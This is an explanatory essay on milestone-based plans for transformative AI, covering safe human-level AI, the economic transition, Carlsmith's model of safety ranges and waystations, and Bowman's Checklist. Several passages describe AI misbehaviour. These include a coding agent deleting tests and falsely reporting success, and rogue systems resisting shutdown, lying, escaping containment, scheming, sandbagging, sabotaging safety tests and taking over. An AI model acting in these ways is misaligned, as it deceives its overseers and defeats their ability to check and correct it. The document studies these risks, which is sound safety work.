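# Milestone-based strategies for transformative AI: safe human-level AI, a non-catastrophic economic transition, and what depends on them

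## Background: why plans for advanced AI are made in stages

A milestone-based strategy for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) aims for an intermediate state from which the remaining steps should be easier, and leaves most of those steps open. Such strategies respond to a gap in most thinking about AI. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill points out that many of the world's biggest companies are racing to build AI far more capable than any human, while almost nobody has described what a good world would look like after they succeed. Many planners have decided to work out how to reach a nearer goal instead of trying to describe that world.

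### The vocabulary

Human-level AI does most cognitive work about as well as skilled people, though it may be far faster, cheaper and more numerous. A human-level system doing an accountant's job could keep the books, notice that a client's receipts make no sense, call the client, and judge what the tax office will accept. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) sets the bar rather high, above the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks.

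*The Problem*, an essay on the danger of superintelligence, advises against thinking in terms of "human-level" AI. It argues that weak systems will show "a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills" and that strong ones will fall well outside the human range. The first claim is a fair description of today's models. But planners need a name for the period when AI can do a researcher's work and people can still check much of it, and "human-level AI" is the usual one.

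Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. To illustrate what that could involve, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century after 1925 happening ten times as fast. In their scenario, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925, and astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev.

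MacAskill and Moorhouse take such a speed seriously because of how fast AI's cognitive labour is growing. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimated in 2025 that the total cognitive labour of AI systems was growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans. This hardly matters while the AI total is small, but once it rivals the human total, the combined total grows much faster. They expect this to bring a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. Progress would be faster in mathematics and computer science than in drug development, where experiments take time, and human deliberation would hardly speed up.

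Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people, or large organisations of people, at nearly all cognitive tasks. A system would qualify if it could plan military campaigns better than any general staff, design drugs better than any pharmaceutical company and improve AI software faster than its own makers. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, adds two qualifications. Tasks with no room for superiority, such as tic-tac-toe, don't count, and a system can be superintelligent without being anywhere near the most powerful one that technology will ever permit. The second qualification matters a good deal for how far ahead anyone needs to plan.

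Alignment means getting an AI system to have the goals and dispositions its developers intend. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to make a program pass its tests. An aligned agent would fix the program, while a misaligned one might delete the tests and report success. That is a nuisance in a small program, but the same kind of misalignment in an agent that runs a company's computer security or safety research could be very hard to notice and very harmful if missed.

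In automated AI research, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, with little or no human labour. The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time, resembles a small part of this work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a version of the speedrun as a test. Based largely on that test and on information from Anthropic, METR (2026) judged the company's Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than an earlier Claude model at tasks with checkable answers. METR also thought the model was unlikely to be able to automate AI research completely, but was unsure.

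AI research is unusual because its product can help do more of the research. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes this feedback loop. More capable AI supplies more research labour, which leads to more research unless a shortage of computing power for experiments holds it up. More research then yields more capable AI. If these effects are strong enough, progress keeps accelerating even with a fixed stock of chips, which people call an intelligence explosion. Davidson now expects full automation sooner than before, but considers an explosion "far from inevitable", mostly because chips could still become the bottleneck.

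Davidson was reacting to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most detailed outside look so far at whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. A small METR team spent 11 weeks on internal performance data, staffing figures, employee surveys and about 15 interviews. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The speed estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the basis for the estimate.

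### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI agents, meaning models that use tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision, can now finish software jobs that would take a skilled person days. METR measures this by timing people on a large set of tasks and then testing how long a task models can complete. The latest results were published in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. On November 20, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (Euronews, 2026) credits the solution to Anthropic's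 Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certifies it as correct. Models do less well on work without a clear way to check the answer. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The research group Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own office, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. These systems are still not human-level AI, because most skilled jobs contain a lot of the work they do badly.

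### Three dangers

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario also called Plan A, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists problems that the extra years could reduce: people losing control of AI, power concentrating in a few companies and countries, massive job loss, and governments having too little time to work out policy. The lack of time makes the other three problems harder to handle. Staged strategies repeatedly address control of AI, concentration of power, and jobs.

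Carlsmith describes an AI system as having "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its designer nor its user intended, for example by resisting shutdown, lying about its capabilities, or escaping from the computers meant to contain it. Power is useful for almost any goal, so systems with very different goals could all have some reason to seek it, even if they don't hate people. Loss of control is the extreme case, in which rogue systems become the dominant actors on the planet and people are sidelined or dead.

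An AI takeover could be messy, with many systems pursuing different ends and fighting each other. It could also start from very different places. At one extreme, a system that nobody has put to use escapes from a secure laboratory. At the other, AI systems already run the companies, courts and armies with everyone's consent, and then stop doing as people wish. A rogue system would have less power left to seize if people had already given more of it away voluntarily.

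AI that does exactly what it's told brings a different danger, which is that a small group of people could control it. Rulers have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse an order. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that loyal automated armies and bureaucracies would let a leader rule with a far smaller coalition. Fast growth could also concentrate power without a coup. In a toy model of theirs, every economy follows the same path, with output at time *t* equal to *e* raised to the power *t*², but one economy is one unit of time ahead. The ratio of the leader's output to a follower's is then *e* raised to the power 2*t* + 1, which is about 20 at time 1 and 150 at time 2. Under ordinary exponential growth, that ratio would stay constant. Nobody knows whether a real economy would grow like this, so the model gives a reason to worry about small leads but doesn't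 forecast how large they would become.

The last danger is economic, and it could arise without a rogue system or a would-be dictator. If AI does most work better and more cheaply than people, wages fall or disappear for anyone who works for a living. Plan A is a slowdown scenario that its authors recommend and that is meant to describe a future that goes well. Even there, the American economy still roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* gives these figures in its introduction to an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A.

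People could lose political influence as well as income. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes, work and military service has reasons to listen to them, and those reasons weaken as it comes to depend on them less. MacAskill and Moorhouse, drawing on work by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, describe a process in which people voluntarily hand one function after another to more competent AI systems until they have lost their influence. Competition may speed this up, since a firm or country that keeps people in these roles could lose to one that doesn't. Carlsmith's definition of losing control excludes such voluntary transfers, so a plan that dealt only with rogue AI could achieve its aim and still leave people without influence.

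### Why the plans stop short of the end

An older way to plan is to describe the ideal society and work backwards. In *Viatopia*, MacAskill objects that people since Plato's *Republic* have confidently designed perfect societies, and later generations have found most of them appalling. There is little reason to think that people now would do better, especially as they would be designing for a world that contains kinds of minds nobody has encountered. MacAskill compares this to being lost in the wilderness, where travellers may not know where they should end up but can still see that it makes sense to climb to higher ground.

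Ignorance about superintelligence affects engineering as well as politics. Researchers can't test safety methods on systems that don't exist yet, and a method that works for one generation may fail for a much stronger one. Carlsmith concludes that it makes more sense to reach some minimal superintelligence safely, and then get its help with whatever comes next, than to try now to think through every challenge of building the most powerful AI possible. He reasons that if such a system tried its hardest and reported that it could see no safe way to go further, unaided humans wouldn't have found one either.

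The same reasoning applies one step earlier. Systems close to human level, perhaps with a lopsided mix of skills, should arrive before superintelligence, and they might be able to find flaws in their successors or help governments check that rivals are keeping to an agreement. In a later essay, *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Carlsmith quotes the former goal of a team at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and use large amounts of computing power to scale up its work. On this view, people in 2026 only have to solve the smaller problem of building a trustworthy helper, rather than aligning superintelligence themselves, though nobody has shown that building such a helper is easy.

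*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) rejects the plan to build an expert AI researcher, have it solve alignment, and then deploy safe general AI. The post accepts that a safe AI researcher ought to be easier to build than a safe general system, because AI research is a narrower task with fewer openings for attack, but says an "AI scientist" still won't solve the problem. It also doubts that resembling human intelligence would be enough to make AI safe. People have had thousands of years to learn how human minds go wrong and still haven't worked out how to get along, and AI changes much faster than people do.

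Timing is also a problem. *The Problem* holds that AI is unlikely to stay near the level of the best human scientists for long, because adding computing power to an AI system is far easier than enlarging a human brain. If so, the helpers might have little time to help before much stronger systems overtake them. Carlsmith also acknowledges that a developer could get safe help from superintelligence and still be too late because a less careful rival had already let a rogue system loose.

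Even a perfectly trustworthy AI would leave some problems unsolved. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that certain problems arrive before aligned superintelligence does, and that some solutions work only if people adopt them early. An agreement to share power, for example, is much easier to reach while nobody knows who will end up with the most. Mass unemployment could begin well before any AI system is wise enough to advise on it. A plan that stops short of the final outcome therefore still needs to address society as well as AI, and two milestones cover much of both.

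The first milestone is roughly human-level AI that people can use safely, above all for research on making stronger systems safe. The second is an economy in which labour is automated without catastrophe, so that people keep enough income and influence to help decide what comes next.

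## What a milestone is, and the case for planning by milestones

Safe human-level AI and a non-catastrophic economic transition are both intermediate states, and there is little reason to aim for them unless they make later stages easier. A strategy built on milestones therefore needs an explanation of what makes those later stages hard. *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) gives a detailed one. It covers only the loss of control of AI, but much of it applies to other dangers.

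### Carlsmith's model

Carlsmith counts two outcomes as acceptable. In "victory", people keep control and get the main benefits of superintelligence. In "costly non-failure", they keep control but give up some of those benefits, perhaps by never building superintelligent agents.

The outcome depends partly on technical facts that people can discover but can't change, which Carlsmith calls the problem profile. For example, some ways of training an AI may reliably produce "scheming", in which a model behaves well under supervision while pursuing goals of its own, and others may not. Keeping an AI's reasoning readable to people may reduce its performance a little or a lot. People can change the competence profile, which is the range of problem profiles that their civilisation would get through without losing control.

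The overall chance of success is the probability of facing each possible problem profile multiplied by the probability of coping with it, summed over all the profiles. Suppose, using invented numbers, that alignment has a 30% chance of being easy, a 50% chance of being moderately hard and a 20% chance of being very hard, and that people would cope in 95%, 50% and 5% of those cases, respectively. The overall chance of success is then 54.5%. If better safety research raised the chance of coping with the moderately hard case from 50% to 70%, the total would rise by 10 percentage points. The same 20-point gain in the very hard case would add only 4 points and would probably take more work.

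This is why Carlsmith wants to improve the odds wherever the gain is largest, rather than insist on safety under every possible profile. A planner who focuses only on the worst case might prepare for a world where anyone can turn an old iPhone into a misaligned superintelligence, and so propose a very coercive world government. But Carlsmith is also disturbed by how many plans would end in our deaths if the problem turned out to be hard.

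In his model of how people cope, each AI developer has a capability frontier, which is the most powerful AI it has built or used so far, and a safety range, which extends up to the most powerful AI it could build and use safely. The developer is safe as long as its frontier stays inside its range. To get superintelligence safely, someone has to extend their range until it includes superintelligence, and no developer can go beyond its own range in the meantime.

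Three "security factors" keep the frontier inside the range:

- Safety progress extends the range. It includes better control over what an AI wants, tighter limits on what it can do, and stronger defences in the outside world against an AI that goes rogue.
- Risk evaluation is how developers find out where the frontier and the limit of the range are. They can use tests for dangerous abilities, forecasts, and safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe in a given use.
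- Capability restraint stops or redirects development that would go past the limit. A company can hold back by itself, rivals can make an agreement they know how to check, or a government can restrict access to chips.

Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave where some of the walls are covered in slime that gives off poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts slime safely (safety progress), a weak torch for spotting it (risk evaluation), and the ability to stand still until the way is clear (capability restraint). With a better torch, they would spend much less time standing still. Likewise, a developer who can only guess where its safety range ends has to stop well short of the likely limit, so it may forgo capabilities it could have developed safely.

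The danger grows when there are several developers. Each has its own frontier and range, and a careful, well-informed developer may still take risks because it fears that a careless rival will get ahead. Developers also help one another, for instance by publishing safety research or sharing tests. Carlsmith adds a catch-all factor called "backdrop capacity", which includes public health, education, the quality of government and the ability to settle conflicts. An economic milestone is relevant to backdrop capacity. If mass unemployment destroyed trust in government, it would become harder to regulate AI companies or negotiate with other countries, even if the AI systems were no more dangerous than before.

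### Waystations

Today's people and AI systems can do some of the work of improving these factors. Carlsmith also considers labour that may become available later, from more capable AI systems or people with enhanced abilities. Several of his "waystations", his word for milestones, consist of getting safe access to one of these new sources of labour. The one that interests him most is the automated alignment researcher that OpenAI once set out to build. Another is a narrow scientific AI that helps people enhance themselves.

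Other waystations strengthen a security factor directly. Mathematicians might learn to prove that an AI system has certain safety properties, or researchers might get much better at understanding what happens inside a model. Countries that take the risks seriously might form a coalition powerful enough to set the terms for everyone else. Governments might ban some types of AI, such as general-purpose autonomous agents, and allow tools that don't act by themselves.

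All of these sound useful, but by Carlsmith's test a good waystation must also make it clear why the path is much easier from there, since people who reach it still have to plan the rest. AI that helps governments negotiate and enforce a global pause on AI development may not pass this test. It would help if governments wanted a pause but couldn't work out how to check on one another. If they already have the means but lack the will, as Carlsmith suspects they might, it isn't clear how much the extra AI labour would achieve.

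Under this test, many people can each contribute to a milestone, and no single action has to save the world. Some older strategies instead centered on a "pivotal act", in which someone uses a powerful AI to do one thing that drastically improves the situation. Carlsmith dislikes this idea, partly because it assumes that disaster is the default. He also cites the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who argued in 2022 that the search for pivotal acts leads to unrealistic pictures of what AI companies should do.

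### Theories of victory, policy goals, thresholds and dates

A theory of victory is more ambitious than a milestone. The research group Convergence Analysis defines it as an endgame plus a strategy for getting there. The endgame must be a state of existential security, in which the risk of existential catastrophe is very low and stays low. It must also leave humanity free to change its mind about what to do next. The strategy must be plausible and give people something to do, so hoping for a technical barrier doesn't count. Ideally, the theory would also work across many scenarios, perhaps as a set of rules for switching between plans.

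Convergence Analysis examines three candidates. A moratorium would indefinitely stop AI development beyond a certain level, but would need unprecedented cooperation. An "AI Leviathan" would be a single well-controlled AI, or an agency equipped with one, that stops anyone else from building dangerous systems. Any mistake in its design might be impossible to undo. Defensive acceleration would keep protective uses of AI permanently ahead of harmful ones, although it's often hard to know in advance which technologies will favour defence.

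The early nuclear age produced similar proposals. Shortly after Hiroshima, Bertrand Russell had a clear goal, an international authority with sole power to make atomic bombs, but a terrible way to reach it. He suggested that the United States could use its temporary monopoly to force other countries to disarm, and accepted that this might take "one or two wars". Einstein replied that even a victorious preventive war against the Soviet Union would leave Western Europe in ruins and the winners policing Russia for generations.

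An intermediate policy goal is more modest than a milestone. In late 2022, Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* asked 229 people with relevant knowledge which of these goals they favoured, and 107 replied. The survey defined an intermediate goal as more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular intervention. A comparable goal in global health would be a cheaper malaria vaccine.

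The survey listed 53 goals. Michael Aird, who helped run it, described the results in a 2023 episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Aird on Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk*. Respondents imagined Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, spending $5 million a year on a goal for at least five years, then rated how excited or worried they would be on a scale from -3 to 3. They favoured securing and monitoring the world's largest clusters of AI chips, government spending on security features in the chips, better coordination among leading companies, and persuading more people inside those companies that advanced AI poses massive threats. They disliked some goals, including more government money for AI research in general.

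The answers varied a fair amount, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, roughly the distance between mild and moderate enthusiasm. Respondents typically rated their own answers as moderately robust, so more research or debate might well have changed their minds. The survey also predates ChatGPT, and one of the people behind it at Rethink Priorities later commented that readers might notice some odd omissions as a result.

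A world that achieved one of the 53 goals would mostly still face its old problems. Chips with better security features, for example, wouldn't restrain anyone by themselves. They could be part of a milestone, along with the inspectors, agreements and political support that governments would need to enforce a limit on AI development.

Milestones are achievements, so they also differ from the capability thresholds in companies' safety policies, which serve as warnings. For example, a company might promise to strengthen its security and filters once a model can help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. A checkpoint can combine the two by allowing a company that has crossed a threshold to continue only after it has shown that its safeguards work.

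A forecast date also differs from a milestone, because it is an estimate of when something will happen, whether or not that would be good. Aird recalled that AI risk specialists gave transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by roughly 2042. Such a date helps a planner decide what to start early, but not which state of the world to aim for. A planner who treats the date as a goal may forget to ask what has to be true by then.

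### Three hard cases

A global pause on frontier AI is the most obvious waystation on Carlsmith's list, but much depends on the plan around it. A pause holds the capability frontier still but doesn't extend the safety range. If safety research also stopped, people would face the same danger after the pause as before it. As Carlsmith understands it, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, want a pause followed by human enhancement, so that smarter people can work on alignment. The pause is a milestone in that plan, whereas much the same state of the world is the endgame in the indefinite moratorium that Convergence Analysis considers.

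Whole brain emulation would mean copying the brain's working structure into a computer accurately enough to preserve a person's abilities and motives. Since emulations could run fast and in large numbers, people could get a huge research workforce without first learning how to give an artificial mind the right goals. This would make the path easier, but by less than it seems, because human motives don't guarantee safety, as Carlsmith points out. People are used to living with one another partly because no individual can take over the world, and there is little historical evidence that humans would refuse the chance. Humans also tend to be less willing than a well-designed AI might be to let others shut them down or modify them.

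Emulation might also take so long to develop that it would require pausing AI first. A milestone should be easier to reach than the goal it is meant to help with, and that may not be true of a plan that has to stop AI worldwide for decades before it can start on alignment.

Carlsmith also lists "mutually-assured AI malfunction", a stand-off in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, and sometimes do it. This restrains development without requiring much trust. Convergence Analysis argues that mutually assured destruction, the nuclear precedent, does not amount to existential security, because it works only if nuclear powers behave rationally enough. A reader commenting on the same piece doubts that a balance between several AI powers would last more than a few years, since each would still have a reason to race and rapid progress would keep changing what they could do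 to one another.

If such a stand-off had a 5% chance of breaking down each year, it would have about a 60% chance of lasting ten years and less than an 8% chance of lasting fifty. It would therefore be a poor long-term arrangement, though it might be a decent position to negotiate from. It would count as a milestone if the threat of sabotage led governments to negotiate. If the threat led them to hide their projects in bunkers, risk would be harder to evaluate and the prospects from there might be worse than before.

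### The argument, premise by premise

The case for planning by milestones has four premises. Nobody can specify the right end state now. Some intermediate states would make it easier to reach most end states people might want. People can tell when they have reached one of these intermediate states. Effort aimed at reaching an intermediate state does more good than effort aimed directly at an end state.

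Milestones may be useful even before planners have chosen a destination, although an obvious objection is that they can't then know which milestones are on the way. Convergence Analysis opens with the chess champion José Raúl Capablanca, who told students to learn the endgame first, and warns that groups with different unstated endgames may undermine one another. But it also recommends that new players learn the London system, a sound arrangement of pieces that they can set up early in the game without thinking much about the opponent's moves. This arrangement is useful long before anyone can see how the game will end. The endgame that Convergence Analysis asks for is also fairly unspecific. It has to be safe and keep options open, but it doesn't have to settle how people should live.

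Even if the end is unknown, milestones other than aligned superintelligence matter, because it might come too late to sort out everything else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* agrees that some work can wait. For example, there isn't much point in searching by hand for drugs that an AI may soon find in bulk. But a would-be dictator could seize a country with AI of intermediate ability, and a later superintelligence under that dictator's control wouldn't undo that. New institutions and treaties can also take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed that up much.

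Aird gives the ability to track AI chips as an example of a state that helps with most ends, since it would help either a coalition led by the United States or an international body prevent dangerous AI development. Aird's counterexample is the American restrictions on chip exports to China in October 2022. They probably made prevention easier for a US-led coalition, because they kept more of the world's AI capacity in the West, but they may have made it harder for an international body by raising tensions. So planners can leave the end state open, but they still need a rough list of the ends they might want, and should check each milestone against it.

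A bigger problem is speed. An intermediate state helps only if people have time to use it, and AI may progress too quickly for that. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), treats progress from human-level AI to superintelligence as a continuum. If that is right, there is no natural stopping point. The report discusses frictions and bottlenecks that could slow progress, but a plan that relies on them works only if they happen to slow it enough.

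A deliberate stop might involve fewer people than it seems. In an interview with Tom Reed, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, says that getting fewer than ten people to agree could be enough to slow development: the heads of AI companies, a couple of national leaders and perhaps some people in China. He adds that none of the company heads want to hear this, and that they are interested only in joint steps. The small number is encouraging, though each of these people has strong reasons to continue development.

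Preparation can also make a short stay at a milestone more valuable. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends collecting specialised data early, so that AI becomes useful for important problems sooner, and removing procurement rules that would keep officials from using it. Gaining even a few months could matter a lot when progress is very fast. Some milestones also don't require AI progress to pause. A working inspection agency might still be useful for the next generation of models, though rapid progress is more of a problem for safe human-level AI.

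Another danger is declaring a milestone reached too early, which companies have commercial reasons to do. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) observes that some of them now treat human-level AI as a stage on the way to superintelligence. They can then market each small gain on a benchmark as a necessary stepping stone, while leaving open whether outsiders can audit the system, who is liable for harm, and how an injured person could get redress. A false milestone may be worse than none, because people who believe they have reached safety stop looking for danger.

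The obvious remedy is to write down the conditions beforehand, including safety and accountability, and let an outside party decide whether the developer has met them. This works well for a milestone like a cheaper vaccine, which people can price and test. It works less well for a trustworthy AI, because a deceptive model might pass the same tests. The premise that people can recognise a milestone is therefore the weakest of the four for AI safety, and a milestone's value depends heavily on the quality of the tests.

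Finally, it may be a mistake to aim at any particular state. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with people in the field, reports that a few thought the field already spends too much time on theories of how its work will have an impact. One plan that came up in the Rethink Priorities survey was to muddle through by improving institutions year by year and relying on many imperfect layers of defence. Aird compares these layers to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. Ten layers that each stop half of all failures would let through only about one in a thousand, if they fail independently. Carlsmith is sympathetic to this approach, since his basic aim is to improve competence wherever a little more effort does the most good, and he is happy to work towards many waystations at once.

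Gradual improvement is probably the right approach for things like computer security, where every repaired flaw helps a little. Other things are worth much less until they are complete. If inspectors can see only half of the world's AI chips, a cheating government can use the other half. Some things also have to be started early. In 2023, Aird thought that a treaty was less likely to succeed than voluntary action by companies, but that some people should start on one anyway, because a treaty can't be rushed at the end, while companies can change course quickly. A planner who only looks for the best next step might never start something that takes ten years.

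### Resilience instead of stages

A more basic challenge comes from people who doubt that planners should organise their thinking around AI capability. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to treating AI as something like a separate species. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they didn't mean that AI's effects would be small. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) now call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit the pace of social transformation more than AI's abilities will.

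Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their example. Sceptics doubt that superintelligence would quickly cure nearly every disease, because testing drugs on people takes years however quickly an AI invents them. Kapoor and colleagues agree that testing is the bottleneck and ask what to do about it, for instance whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing or regulators could work differently. A milestone defined by what AI can do would not measure progress on this bottleneck, and a country could have human-level AI for years with little improvement in its hospitals.

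Their argument about danger is also serious. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, it won't be enough for the most careful company, or even several companies together, to reach a safety milestone, because other people will have powerful models anyway. Alignment is then only one defence among many. They want resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence, to become central. Hospitals that can keep working through a cyberattack are better off whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign army or a rogue AI, and whether superintelligence arrives in 2028, in 2060 or never. A staged plan has to get the stages roughly right, while much resilience work is useful even if every forecast is wrong.

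The weak point is that harm may not have to pass through the same bottlenecks as benefit. An AI can break into a computer network without the trials, doctors and regulatory approval that a new drug needs. AI research could be another exception, because a company that builds AI can adopt its own tools at once and does much of the work on its own computers. If AI systems can take over that work, their capabilities could get far ahead of the institutions that are supposed to set the pace, and hospitals might face a much stronger attacker than they had prepared for.

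Kapoor and colleagues take that possibility seriously and plan to measure it. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers, which most tests of automated AI research use, and on open-ended work. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the results. They intend to repeat the experiment regularly with better models. If reviewers start accepting the papers, relying on institutions to set the pace will become much riskier, and the case for deciding in advance where to stop will get stronger.

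## Safe human-level AI: what the milestone consists of

Writing a paper that expert reviewers accept would be good evidence of human-level research ability, but planners still have to decide what else human-level AI should be able to do. That depends on what they want it for, which here is mainly research on making stronger systems safe.

### How good is human-level?

Sam Bowman's *The Checklist* (2024) sets the threshold at AI that could replace people in every job they can do remotely, including AI research. Bowman, who led a safety research group at Anthropic when he wrote it, calls this transformative AI, a more specific definition than the comparison with the industrial revolution. His definition requires a "drop-in" replacement, meaning that an employer could give the AI a new hire's accounts and instructions without redesigning the job around it.

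The AI Futures Project distinguishes two grades of AI capability. Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that a superhuman AI researcher fully automates AI research, though despite its name it only has to be as good as the top human researchers. A top-expert-dominating AI can automate nearly all white-collar work, so it is closer to Bowman's remote worker. It is probably also harder to build because it can't have many weak spots, whereas a superhuman AI researcher could be hopeless at reading an X-ray or calming an angry customer.

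AI capable of driving an intelligence explosion may arrive while most office workers still have their jobs. A government that waits for mass automation of office work before concluding that AI has reached human level could therefore act too late.

Neither grade quite fits safety research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith borrows alignment researcher Jan Leike's term "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) for AI that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Such a system wouldn't need to be good at unrelated work such as accounting. But a superhuman AI researcher might not qualify, because a system can be very good at making models more capable and still judge their safety poorly. If AI becomes a superhuman AI researcher well before anyone has an alignment MVP, capabilities research will speed up while safety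 research still depends on a small number of people.

### What "safe" has to cover

A safe system doesn't seek power or sabotage its work. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, wants this to hold even on "dangerous inputs", situations where going rogue could succeed. Good behaviour in a sealed test environment is weaker evidence of safety, since a rogue system might gain nothing by misbehaving there. Sabotage could be subtle. For example, an AI that designs a test for hidden goals could leave a flaw that keeps the test from detecting its successor's.

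The milestone also requires that people can draw out the system's full ability on useful tasks. An AI that never hurts anyone but produces mediocre safety research, when it could do excellent work, doesn't meet it. The AI might be "sandbagging" (deliberately holding back), but there are also innocent explanations. Carlsmith points out that alignment is a young field, with few examples of good work to train on and few experts to give feedback. The developer may also not have made the effort to adapt the model to the job.

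Finally, bad actors must not be able to use the AI to do great harm. A perfectly obedient AI would also obey a thief, so Bowman stresses protecting a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who steals them can strip out the safeguards. He thinks early human-level systems will need security that stops all but the most sophisticated attacks by states. He also wants monitoring and filters that would prevent serious harm even if the AI were trying to cause it.

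Bowman doesn't think alignment has to be perfect at this stage, because nobody would yet trust the AI with the highest-stakes decisions and people would be fairly likely to catch misbehaviour before it became a global catastrophe. But he wants a system that Anthropic can release widely, partly so that others benefit and partly so that the company stays in business. A research assistant that is safe only inside the company and under heavy expert monitoring wouldn't satisfy him.

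The commercial reason is understandable, but it makes the milestone harder to reach. A closely watched assistant inside one company could already do a lot of alignment research, and the public would have no opportunity to misuse it. For safety purposes, that should count as reaching the milestone, as long as the company can afford to keep the assistant internal while its rivals sell their systems.

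### A brilliant mathematician and a billion workers

An AI could prove theorems beyond any mathematician but have poor judgement on open-ended questions, and today's models aren't far from this. Such an AI wouldn't be a drop-in worker, and it couldn't fully automate AI research, which involves deciding what is worth trying. It could still do some of the work that people want from the milestone, because they can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. But somebody would have to state the theorem first, and the AI would be bad at deciding which mathematical property would make an AI safe, because that question is open-ended.

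AI might need strong safeguards even before it reaches human level. Genewein and colleagues list among recent AI achievements the discovery of nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux operating system that could give users powers they shouldn't have. The AI also drafted patches, but an attacker could skip that step. A company that waits for human-level AI before taking misuse seriously will therefore be late.

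A billion copies of a system that is human-level in every respect, each running at 100 times human speed, would supply as much labour as 100 billion people. Together they might count as a superintelligence, even though no single copy does.

Such a population could also appear quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute" grows tenfold a year. They multiply the yearly gains from better chips (1.5 times), greater spending (2.5 times) and more efficient algorithms (3 times), and round the result down from 11.25. At that rate, a company that could run a million human-level copies could run a billion three years later, if each copy still needed the same effective compute.

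The number of AI agents at work changes what "safe" requires. In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing figures on its own AI workforce with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that about 30,000 agents are at work at any time. In August they made more than a billion decisions, and a monitor blocked about 0.002% of these, or more than 20,000 actions. A billion agents behaving the same way would have nearly 700 million actions blocked each month.

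A definition of the milestone should therefore specify how many copies may run, how fast, and with what supervision. A few thousand human-level AI researchers whose work people can spot-check are a reasonable target, but a billion would raise most of the problems of superintelligence.

### Bowman's three chapters

Bowman divides the work into chapters according to what the strongest models can do. Most of it falls in "Preparation", before any model is a drop-in remote worker. In this chapter, a developer has to largely solve alignment for the first human-level systems, build safeguards around them, secure the weights, and learn to write safety cases. It also needs a safety policy strict enough to pass what Bowman calls the LeCun Test. A policy passes if another company would behave safely, or at least fail very visibly, after adopting it and putting someone in charge who thinks the dangers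 are mostly nonsense.

Other tasks in this chapter are less technical. Bowman wants widely trusted outside organisations to judge safety cases, and companies to prepare for a pause so that it wouldn't ruin their finances and morale. He also says staying close to the frontier is perhaps the top priority, subject to safety constraints, because safety research depends on access to the best models. This conclusion serves an AI company's own interests, and if several companies act on it, they will push one another to develop AI faster.

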